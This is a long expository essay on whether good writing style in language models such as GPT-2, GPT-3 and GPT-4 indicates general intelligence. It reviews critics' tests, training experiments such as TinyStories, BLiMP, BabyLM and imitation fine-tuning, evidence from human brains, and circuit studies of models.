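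Nostalgebraist also gave GPT-2 the wug test, which psychologists use to find out whether children have learned the rules of word formation. A researcher shows a child a picture of an invented creature, calls it a wug, and asks what two of them are called. Young children can usually answer "wugs", despite never having heard the word. GPT-2's results were "kind of equivocal". It could write like an accomplished adult but was unreliable on a task that small children manage, so he concluded that it is possible to "run without being able to walk".

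Nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2's writing had to teach linguists something. Marcus had said that neural networks have no direct way of handling compositionality, which means building the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. Nostalgebraist reasoned that either GPT-2 handled it in some hidden way, as Marcus's own 2001 book had said a network might, or it is possible to write well without it. He said GPT-2 knew nothing about the world and could write anyway, which makes his essay evidence against the claim that good style requires general intelligence.

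In the discussion that followed, a commenter pointed out that linguists had long accepted that people choose words partly by association. Thinking of "goose", for example, makes "duck" come to mind more easily. Nostalgebraist conceded that style might largely consist of choosing words to fill places in a sentence. That would make GPT-2's style less surprising than its syntax, which he said impressed him more. He was most impressed that one mechanism had produced both, since linguists might have expected each to need its own. In another reply, a commenter denied that style and syntax differ sharply, arguing that syntax is just style that a whole community shares.

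A writer who has already decided to report a king's death needs a good ear to choose between "the king died" and "the monarch perished", but hardly any knowledge of kings. Style in this narrow sense may be the part of writing that needs the least understanding, so it may be weak evidence of general intelligence.

Nostalgebraist revisited his essay about a year later. He still thought that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language and that scholars were neglecting it. But he no longer thought that the transformer, the type of network GPT-2 uses, was specially suited to language. OpenAI research from 2020 had suggested that an older type might do as well with enough data and computing power, and that transformers also worked well on images, video and mathematics. He also admitted exaggerating how closely modern networks resembled what Marcus had wanted in 2001, possibly because he liked the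 irony. These corrections weaken his suggestion that GPT-2 might reveal how the brain handles language, but don't affect his observations of what GPT-2 could write.

### Marcus's questions

In The Gradient, Marcus described giving GPT-2 the start of a short text whose correct ending depended on a fact or an inference, and letting it finish the text. He granted that GPT-2 wrote grammatical and idiomatic sentences, usually kept to the topic and characters it was given, and handled typing errors well. But it often got the ending wrong. For example, it gave a total of five trophies when one was added to two on a table, and 24 cookies when four plates held one each.

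GPT-2 did better on languages at first. It continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and gave suitable languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five places that he expected to appear less often in the training text, and only one answer was suitable. GPT-2 gave Creole for Mykonos, a Greek island, and English for Hamburg. He also told GPT-2 that a man came from Delphi, in Greece, and asked for the man's most likely language. On three tries it answered Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". It had learned that the name of a language should come next, but not how to work out which one. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a set of test questions that Marcus had presented at a conference the month before. He gave no human score for comparison.

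From these failures Marcus concluded that "prediction does not equal understanding". He was answering Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that people often understand sentences they didn't predict. Shakespeare's audience was probably surprised when he compared someone to a summer's day, but could still follow him. This shows that understanding doesn't require perfect prediction, but it doesn't refute Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would be enough for understanding. Marcus's conclusion is better supported for GPT-2 itself, a very imperfect predictor whose output could have a number in the right place but the wrong number.

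He compared GPT-2 to Eliza, which worked almost entirely by matching keywords. He thought GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than Eliza did and just had "a larger database". This is the original form of the pattern-matching objection, which holds that a model's fluency comes from regularities in a huge amount of text and that any appearance of understanding is an illusion.

A weakness of Marcus's method is that a base model continues text rather than answering test questions. For Trenton, New Jersey, one of his five places, GPT-2 gave Spanish. Alexander defended that answer in *My Bet* (2022), after a later model also gave it. He argued that Americans writing for other Americans don't announce that they speak fluent English, so someone from Trenton who mentions being fluent in a language probably means another one. When he gave the later model the start of a sentence about the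 most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, it answered "English". A wrong ending may therefore reflect a good guess about what people write, though it is harder to explain the errors about trophies and cookies this way.

### Between understanding and imitation

The essay *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* takes a position between nostalgebraist's enthusiasm and Marcus's dismissal. Its author asked GPT-2 several times what "decapitated" meant in a sentence about Indiana Jones ducking as he entered a cave. Most answers involved cutting something off or killing someone, but only one mentioned a head. GPT-2 seemed to have connected the word to roughly the right ideas, as a student might after seeing it a few times in books.

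GPT-2 was much worse at telling a statement from its opposite. The essay describes an experiment with pairs of sentences, such as one saying that people need their air conditioner on a hot day and one saying they don't. GPT-2 did worse than chance at giving the sensible sentence the higher probability. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so a model that relies on which words go together has little basis for distinguishing them. This may also explain what one commenter called the "GPT swerve". The commenter's example is a sentence that begins in favour of recycling and ends "that's why we are against recycling".

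Another commenter thought the essay's tests of understanding could mislead. Teachers ask students to define a word or summarise a passage because students who can do so can usually reason about the subject too. GPT-2 could often pass such tests but reasoned badly, so the correlation that makes the tests useful for people did not hold for the model. The same problem arises when a reader treats good style as a sign of intelligence.

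Alexander saw the mistakes but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He wrote in Slate Star Codex that the battle scene got the big picture right, since good defeats evil and the heroes make speeches, but got the details wrong. Characters appear and vanish, and the number of Rings switches between one and two. He thought it read like a dream. He favoured the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns about the world by correcting its errors. On this theory, the brain keeps predicting during sleep with nothing to correct it, much as GPT-2 does when it writes.

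He considered several explanations of the resemblance and admitted that he didn't understand some of the neuroscience. The simplest was that dreams and GPT-2 samples both come from weak predictors. Keeping track of characters and settings may be the hardest part of prediction, and so the first to fail when a brain or a program lacks power. The resemblance is poor evidence that GPT-2 works like a brain, but if the mistakes come from a lack of power, a larger model of the same kind should make fewer of them. Marcus thought that GPT-2 lacked something more basic and that researchers should consider investing in different approaches.

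### Asking the questions again

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis described many new failures they had found in GPT-3. Given a story in which a person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis acknowledged that they had designed the questions to be difficult. They had also tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3 and dropped those it answered reasonably, and they kept no record of the ones they dropped. Their list of failures is therefore as selective as OpenAI's list of successes, and neither shows how often a model succeeds or fails.

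In 2022 Alexander tried many of the same questions on an improved GPT-3. He reported in *My Bet* that it got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, and he scored it four and a half out of six on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepted that the model had improved somewhat, but he passed on Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only questions the older models got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if the new one had got worse at others. When Davis ran the full set of questions from the GPT-3 article, he found a smaller improvement, and worse answers to some questions.

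Retesting a model only on the questions it got wrong can make it seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 40% of the time, at random. If a critic collects the questions it gets wrong and asks them again, it will get about 40% of them right. Its score on those questions rises from zero to about 40%, although the model hasn't changed. This effect is relevant to GPT-2, whose answers varied a great deal from one try to the next.

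According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 questions in Alexander's post. A model with a 40% chance on each would do that about once in a million attempts, so chance can't explain the result. Some commenters suspected that GPT-4 had seen the questions during training. One replied that the published articles mostly paired the questions with wrong answers, so simple copying should have reproduced the mistakes. Another reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Today's leading models no longer make these particular errors, and their stories don't usually move from morning to dusk in one sentence.

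Marcus said in 2022 that fixing individual examples would not fix the underlying problem, which was that the systems had no real model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in the next model, GPT-4, within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) because he agreed that they could. He and Marcus disagreed mainly about what those failures would mean.

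Calling a model a pattern matcher doesn't settle that question, because the phrase can mean several things. *Against LLM Reductionism* (2023) points out that it may suggest a system that only memorises, but that one small network found a general method for a type of addition and could apply it to sums it had not seen. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) criticises the related comparison of language models to Wikipedia. Wikipedia can't think, but it also can't translate a text or do someone's homework, which language models can do. The pattern-matching objection is persuasive only if its proponents can identify tasks that pattern matching can't do.

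Two commenters on the GPT-4 results disagreed about critics' continuing search for new weaknesses. One thought the search was reasonable, since nobody has a complete list of what human intelligence includes and a system that lacks some important part of it isn't generally intelligent. The other replied that if some class of problems really is beyond these models, somebody should be able to build a benchmark from it that the models fail year after year.

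## Training experiments that separate style from other abilities

Marcus, Constantin and the other close readers studied models that others had trained. Researchers who train their own models can change one thing at a time, such as the number of parameters or the amount of text, and see which abilities change with it. In most of these experiments, models learned a convincing style with far less training than they needed for knowledge or reasoning. But the styles were narrow, so the results are weaker evidence against the claim that style requires general intelligence.

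### Very small models that tell coherent stories

In early 2023, models of about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of consistent English. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether this was because English is difficult or because the training text covered so many subjects. A model trained on Wikipedia has to store facts about thousands of subjects while it learns to write. To avoid this, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate a training set of short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tend to repeat themselves, each request included three random words from a list of about 1,500, and often a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending.

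Eldan and Li trained about two dozen small models on these stories. They wrote about 50 story openings, had each model complete every opening ten times, and asked GPT-4 to grade the completions out of ten as a teacher would. Consistency here means that the completion fits the opening.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on TinyStories | about 1 million | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
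| Trained on TinyStories | about 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| Trained on TinyStories | about 8 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| Trained on TinyStories | about 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-2 (large) | 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | not published | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The model with 2.5 million parameters beat a version of GPT-2 about 300 times its size. Eldan and Li also found that the abilities appear in order. Grammar levels off first, consistency improves sharply between the two smallest models in the table, and creativity is still well short of GPT-4's in the largest model they trained. Grammar is ahead of the other two, but not by much. If each score is rescaled so that 0 is the worst model and 1 is GPT-4, the smallest model in the table gets 0.41 for grammar, 0.27 for consistency and 0.33 for creativity, and the 28-million-parameter model gets 0.91,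 0.87 and 0.74.

Individual completions show the difference more clearly than the averages. In one opening, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder, the ladder falls, and a park ranger sees that she is stuck. A model with 21 million parameters but only one layer (one step of processing, compared with eight in the models in the table) continued the story with "Lucy quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy". GPT-4 gave this completion 8 for grammar and 7 for consistency, which is generous because Lucy was the one who was stuck. The one-layer model got some questions of fact right but failed every test of keeping track of a story. A model with more layers but very little room to represent each word was better at keeping track of a story than at questions of fact.

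The small models could also write better than GPT-2 despite having less factual knowledge. Given an opening in which Jane dislikes Tom's soup, the 28-million-parameter model wrote that Tom apologised and found her some bread and cheese. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a character shout "I like my soup old and fresh!" But when a child in another opening asked what language people speak in France, GPT-2 completed the story with French, while the 28-million-parameter model completed it with English.

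Eldan and Li argue that coherent text always takes some knowledge and some logic, and they found a little of both in their models. In one story, Lily likes cats and dogs, and her mother refuses her a dog. The model with 33 million parameters has Lily ask her father for a cat, while the model with 2.5 million has her ask for a dog again. The experiment therefore produced coherent prose from models with some reasoning, but that reasoning covers little beyond a toddler's world, which is very far from general intelligence.

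Later work suggests that these findings depend partly on the genre of the text and the method of training. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) introduced a successor dataset with more varied grammar and syntax, which models find harder to predict. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) trained small storytelling models with feedback from a larger model, which scored their stories for readability, coherence and creativity. Readability was the hardest to score well on. Creativity and coherence improved while grammar hardly changed, so the tendency for grammar to come first may be specific to models that learn by predicting text.

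### How much text grammar and common sense need

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of training text instead of the size of the model. They tested versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words rather than by continuing a text. Some versions were trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books, and the standard version on about 30 billion words, including news and web pages.

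They tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one small edit. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as with "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The figures below for up to 1 billion words are averages over three models.

| Words of training text | Score on BLiMP |
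|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6% |
| 10 million | 72.0% |
| 100 million | 78.4% |
| 1 billion | 81.8% |
| 30 billion | 85.4% |
| People | 88.6% |

The first hundredfold increase in text added about 20 points, and the next three-hundredfold increase added only 7. Models learned nearly all they would learn about agreement between words from the first 10 million words. They never mastered some points of grammar that depend on meaning. For example, people find "nobody ate more than two cookies" fine and "nobody ate at least two cookies" odd. On sentences of this kind, even the standard RoBERTa scored only 69.8%, while people scored 86.6%.

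By contrast, scores on common-sense pronoun problems like those in Winogrande rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on five language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and choosing the more likely cause of an event. On most of these, the models improved fastest after 1 billion words, with little sign of levelling off at 30 billion.

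The gap is large enough to be credible even though its exact size is uncertain. The pronoun results were noisy, and the 30-billion-word model was trained on different kinds of text as well as more of it. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Raffel and colleagues in which models trained on about 500 million words did about as well on similar tasks as models trained on 34 billion. The models with the smaller set went through it repeatedly until they had processed as many words in total, so some of the apparent need for more text may be a need for more training. BLiMP also tests only whether a model prefers correct sentences, which is much less demanding than writing a good page. It measures formal competence, which is necessary for fluent style but not sufficient.

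Since 2023, researchers in the yearly BabyLM competition have trained models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Children hear roughly that much while learning to talk. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All of them fell short of that model, and of people, on tests of language understanding, which involve fine-tuning each model on the task. The organisers considered using zero-shot prompting instead, which gives a model a task with no examples. They concluded that training on so little text doesn't allow robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the input alone. That ability persuaded Gwern about GPT-3, and it is closer to general intelligence than anything BLiMP measures.

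World knowledge has been the hardest thing to get from small amounts of text. One common test, EWoK, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a plausible scenario than to an implausible one. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that the BabyLM competition's baseline model in its category scored 72.16% on BLiMP, a grammar test, but near chance on EWoK. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a French model trained on 100 million words, whose developers tried to improve its EWoK score with selected Wikipedia articles, dictionary definitions and retrieved text. Every version scored between 49.86% and 50.95%, where chance is 50%.

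The same French study shows how a grammar score can mislead. On one translated test, the model scored 34%, well below chance, because the correct sentences happened to contain rarer words and the model favored common words regardless of grammar. If the correct sentences had contained the more common words instead, the same bias would have produced a high score even in a model that had learned no grammar.

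The content of the text matters as well as the amount. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on speech recorded in the homes of 20 children aged between 6 months and 3 years. On a simple grammar test, a small GPT-2 scored an average of 55.2% when trained on one family's speech and 67.1% when trained on speech from all 20. Its score on EWoK, which tests world knowledge, stayed at about 50%. But when the researchers used up to 200 million words of dialogue written by GPT-4, grammar and world knowledge both improved steadily with more text. Parents talking to toddlers may rarely mention the facts that EWoK tests.

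Children get much more out of the same number of words. According to Charpentier and colleagues, a study by Askari and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words fall well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as being relevant. Children also see, touch and act, so they don't have to learn about the world from text. The early arrival of grammar therefore reflects how these models learn, rather than a law about language and intelligence. In a child, grammar and common sense develop together, so one is a fair sign of the other. The human likelihood ratio fails for models because their grammar arrives early. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a category covering English, Dutch and Chinese, which should show whether the gap is similar in other languages.

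### Copying ChatGPT's manner

By early 2023, many developers were fine-tuning openly available models on ChatGPT's answers. Some announced that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT, and Vicuna's developers put theirs at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers collected from public websites and chat servers.

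For 255 new requests, about 70 paid raters compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which model had written which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues said the imitations' quality surprised them.

They also measured how closely the imitations copied ChatGPT's style. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so they compared two of its answers to see how much agreement was possible.

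| Feature of the answer | LLaMA before | LLaMA after 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT did not improve its factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores for programming and for exam questions in many subjects also stayed flat or fell. When asked how one machine learning method improves on another, the best imitation model gave an answer structured like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but nearly everything in it was wrong.

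Some of the drop on factual questions may come from the scoring, which required an exact match, since a model trained to chat might give the right answer within a longer sentence. But that wouldn't explain why the imitation models didn't improve on the other benchmarks, and the raters' high ratings are hard to reconcile with any of the scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that raters without expert knowledge, or without time to check, mistake a confident and tidy answer for a correct one. GPT-4 made much the same judgments when they used it as a rater, which is a reason for some caution about the marks it gave in *TinyStories*, although the completions printed there show real differences between the models.

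This study does the most to weaken the claim that style usually accompanies general intelligence, at least as a rule for judging models. Anyone with a modest budget could give a weaker model the style of a stronger one. An inexpensive way to make fluent systems without general intelligence raises the 0.8 in the earlier example of updating on a page of good prose, which makes such a page even weaker evidence.

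LLaMA had already learned a great deal from its original training, and fine-tuning changed how it presented what it knew, so the experiment does not show that a model with no abilities can write well. Gudibande and colleagues also found that, although imitating ChatGPT in general copied its style, imitating it on one kind of task improved performance on that task. When they fine-tuned the models on 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 17 to 22 and the 13-billion-parameter model's rose from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31.

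Developers have since had more success fine-tuning small models on a stronger model's written reasoning instead of its finished answers, though this doesn't always work. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small models that copied the look of long reasoning, repeating and questioning their steps without ever reaching an answer. But *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that models trained on such reasoning averaged 90% across six reasoning tasks, with task averages ranging from 67% to 98%. These models also pick up a distinctive style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) notes that one often wrote "wait" and "maybe" and went back over earlier steps, while a model trained only by rewarding correct answers almost never used such words. This style may be part of the ability, because going back over a step can catch a mistake. The 2023 result therefore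 applies to copying polished answers, and doesn't show that imitation can never teach a model to reason.

### Learning one author from scratch

An author's habits take even less training to detect than a chatbot's. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small network of the GPT-2 type on each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each network started with no knowledge of English and trained on 643,041 tokens, about four times the length of *Pride and Prejudice*. The researchers kept back one book by each author for testing.

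They then measured how well each network predicted books that were in none of the training data. In all ten repetitions, which used different training passages and test books, every book had the lowest loss under the network trained on its own author. Choosing the author by lowest loss was therefore always correct. This method also attributed the fifteenth *Oz* book to Ruth Plumly Thompson, as scholars do, although it was first published under L. Frank Baum's name.

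A network could distinguish authors by learning their subjects and characters instead of their style. To check, the researchers trained new networks on altered texts. Networks trained on texts with common function words such as "the" and "of" blanked out still reliably distinguished six of the eight authors. Networks trained on texts with everything except those words blanked out distinguished five, which is better evidence of style because function words reveal little about the plot. Networks trained on texts with each word replaced by its part of speech distinguished only three.

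Stropkay and colleagues note that they tried only eight authors, all writing in English in overlapping periods. The test is also easier than writing in an author's style. The researchers stopped training when the loss reached 3.0, so even on its training text the network had a perplexity of about 20 (e^3 ≈ 20), assuming the loss was measured in nats, as is usual. A network can predict Austen's sentences better than Dickens's and still be unable to write a good page in either style. So the experiment shows that the habits that mark an author are simple enough that a network without broad abilities can detect them. To study whether a model can reproduce those habits well enough to satisfy readers, researchers have fine-tuned much larger models on novelists' work.

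### One style and every style

A defender of the strongest version of the inference can reply that stories for toddlers, a chatbot's lists and one novelist's function words are all narrow styles. GPT-2 impressed people with its range of styles, and a command of every style at once may require far more ability.

Nobody in these studies trained models on a growing number of styles to see what else they learned. The closest evidence is the comparison in *TinyStories*, which partly supports the reply. The largest GPT-2 wrote worse children's stories than the 28-million-parameter model despite being more than 50 times its size, probably because its parameters had to cover everything on the web.

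But a skill can require many parameters without requiring general intelligence. Someone could train a thousand models of 28 million parameters, each on a single genre, and write a simple program to pass the user's opening to the right one. Together the models would have 28 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. If each did as well in its genre as the original does with children's stories, the collection could write a page in any of a thousand styles, but it would still consist of a thousand narrow models. Nobody has built this, and legal or medical prose would surely need larger models than toddlers' stories do.

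The collection would also struggle with a request for a sonnet about tax law, because no specialist would have seen both sonnets and tax law. Combining a style with an unfamiliar subject is a better sign of general ability than producing the style on its usual subjects. But even a small model may be able to combine things it has only seen separately. Eldan and Li trained one set of models to follow instructions, but never showed them a request that gave both a summary of the story and a list of words to include. In the example they print, a model with 33 million parameters followed both.

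The experiments therefore show that a model can write a coherent page in one simple genre without general intelligence. They don't show whether a model could write in every style, on any subject and at any length, without it, though that would test much more than style.

These experiments are more favorable to the forecast that better style predicts general intelligence later on. In *TinyStories*, all the scores rose as the loss fell. In the work by Zhang and colleagues, the models trained on the most text were best at both grammar and understanding. Even in the imitation study, larger base models did better both with raters and on the benchmarks. When developers improve a model's prose by giving it more parameters or more text, its other abilities tend to improve as well, but when they fine-tune it on another model's polished answers, those abilities may not improve. A reader can't tell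 from the prose alone which has happened. Grammar also levels off early, at least on BLiMP, while understanding keeps improving, so grammar becomes a weaker measure of further progress as models become more capable.

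## Language and thought in brains and inside models

In the training experiments, models learned to write fluently before they learned to reason. In people, the two abilities usually occur together, which is why listeners take good speech as a sign of intelligence. But brain damage can impair one and spare the other, and brain scans suggest that they depend on different regions. Researchers have since looked for a similar division inside language models.

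### Verbal ability and intelligence in people

Vocabulary is one of the best single predictors of a person's overall score on an intelligence test. On the Wechsler tests, vocabulary scores correlate with overall scores at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. If the correlation is 0.75, someone who knows more words than 84% of people, equivalent to an IQ of 115, has an expected overall IQ of about 111 (100 + 0.75 × 15). The correlation is slightly inflated because the vocabulary score counts towards the total.

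Listeners predict intelligence much less accurately than a vocabulary test does. When strangers rate people's intelligence from short recordings of their speech, the ratings correlate with test scores at around 0.3. A speaker rated one standard deviation above average would therefore have an expected IQ of about 104 or 105. So speech carries some information about intelligence, but less than the commenters who disagreed with Constantin believed.

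Vocabulary correlates with intelligence in people, probably in part because they learn most words by working out the meaning from context, so those who reason and learn quickly pick up more words. A language model has so much text to learn from that it could acquire an enormous vocabulary even if it learned very inefficiently, so we can't assume the correlation also holds for models.

### When language and thought come apart

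A stroke can destroy most of a person's language and leave much of their thinking intact. Mahowald and colleagues describe people with global aphasia, who can produce and understand only a small set of words. Some can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a 2005 study by Varley and colleagues of patients who had lost most of their grammar. These patients could still do sums with one operation nested inside another, much as clauses are nested in a sentence.

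These cases show that people can think without language. Undermining the inference from style to intelligence requires the opposite case, in which someone speaks well but thinks poorly. Semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease, comes fairly close. Patients can still speak but lose their knowledge of the world, so they may not know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when tested with pictures instead of words. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, usually have a mild to moderate intellectual disability but are often talkative, with a better vocabulary than their other abilities would suggest. Linguists also studied a man named Christopher who could communicate in more than 15 languages but couldn't live independently.

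None of these is a clear case of language without thought. Patients with semantic dementia learned to speak while healthy, and they lose words as the disease progresses. Children with Williams syndrome usually learn to talk late. The human evidence is therefore stronger for intelligence without fluency than for fluency without intelligence.

Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity while someone performs a task, supports the separation of language and thought. Mahowald and colleagues report that a set of regions, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences. This language network doesn't respond in the same way when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code, listen to music or think about someone else's beliefs.

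*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) uses both kinds of evidence to argue that people don't need language to think. According to MIT News (2024), it concludes that language reflects the sophistication of human thought but doesn't produce it. If so, a person's sentences are evidence of thoughts that formed elsewhere in the brain. A model's sentences might instead reflect the thoughts of the people who wrote its training text.

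Others think this view separates language and thought too sharply. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that people thinking about democracy might rehearse conversations about it, so language can improve thought even if thought doesn't require it. Watumull goes further in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts. Language also seems to matter during childhood, since children who gain access to it late develop social reasoning more slowly. An adult with aphasia may therefore retain abilities that language helped build. But even if language helps people learn to think, this doesn't show that every fluent system can think.

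### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues based their distinction between formal and functional competence on this evidence. Formal competence includes knowing which strings of letters could be words, which words fit where, and how to combine them into sentences. Functional competence depends on abilities that people also use without language. In their paper, first released in 2023 and revised in 2024, they sort the successes and failures of models by these two kinds of competence.

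| Ability | Evidence from the human brain | How models did |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and word meaning | Uses the language network | Near human level in English |
| Formal reasoning | Uses the "multiple demand" network, which is active in many difficult tasks | GPT-4 could do sums with small numbers but not large ones |
| World knowledge | Can be lost while speech remains, as in semantic dementia | Many facts, but also false statements and answers that changed with the wording |
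| Keeping track of a situation | Probably uses the "default" network | Errors such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." |
| Social reasoning | Uses the "theory of mind" network | Good with metaphors, worse with sarcasm |

The models could handle not only common phrases but also a rare construction like "surprising though I know it may be", which appeared only 58 times in a collection of 7 billion sentences. But they could also learn a grammatical form without learning what it implies. They recognised the pattern in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", yet had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be better too.

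The paper warns against inferring good thought from good language and against inferring bad language from bad thought. These two fallacies are logically equivalent, so a system that is good at language and bad at thought refutes both. GPT-2 is a clearer example of such a system than any of the patients. In practice, though, different people make the two mistakes. An enthusiast may credit a fluent model with reasoning, while a critic may see it fail at arithmetic and decide that linguists can learn nothing from it.

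Style involves both formal and functional competence. Word choice and idiom are mostly formal. But the language network doesn't seem to track structure above the level of a clause, so people need other parts of the brain to keep a story consistent or build an argument over several pages. Choosing the right tone for a reader also takes some social reasoning. Well-made sentences are therefore evidence of formal competence, and a long, consistent story is also evidence of some functional competence.

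### Looking for the division inside models

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that a model might need separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence, which developers could build in or training might produce. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, checked whether such mechanisms had emerged in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five formal tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and five functional ones, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task almost by itself.

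In one test of subject-verb agreement, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The researchers also ran the model on "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is", and recorded the signals inside it. Then they ran the first phrase again, but replaced the signals on every connection outside a proposed circuit, a subset of the model's connections, with those from the second phrase. If the model still preferred "are", the circuit was enough for the task. They looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. For subject-verb agreement, this circuit contained 0.71% of the model's connections on average.

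They compared circuits in two ways. The first is overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The second is how well one task's circuit performs a different task. A score of 1 means it does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model would with every signal replaced.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median performance on the other task |
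|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Circuits for formal tasks hardly overlapped with one another more than other circuits did, whereas they would overlap heavily if these models had a language network like the brain's. The second measure gave more support to a division, and when the researchers used it to group tasks, all five formal tasks fell into one group. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the circuits showed some separation in what they could do, but that the models had no single region for language. Even within a group the scores were low, so most circuits were of little use for any task but their own.

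*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer division in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers used 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of the model's neurons, the small units that make up each layer. Two tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas. Disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same area, but by only 2.5% on tasks in different areas. Disrupting language neurons had almost no effect on reasoning.

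In one demonstration, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off its language neurons, it made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they switched off its physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can stay fluent after losing some of its ability to reason.

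The division is sharpest among the most important neurons. Tasks in the same area shared 4.3 times as many neurons as tasks in different areas when Han and colleagues counted the top 0.1%, but only 1.4 times as many when they counted the top 5%. Their language tasks were also quite similar to one another, and three of the eight tested agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these". This similarity may explain some of the overlap that they found and Hanna and colleagues didn't.

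Han and colleagues also gave all 46 tasks to the smallest version of GPT-2. Each question came in two versions with different answers, and a model had to get both right, so guessing would score 25%.

| Area | GPT-2 (small) | Average of the six large models |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 77% | 83% |
| Formal reasoning | 3% | 85% |
| Physical reasoning | 5% | 81% |
| Social reasoning | 9% | 77% |

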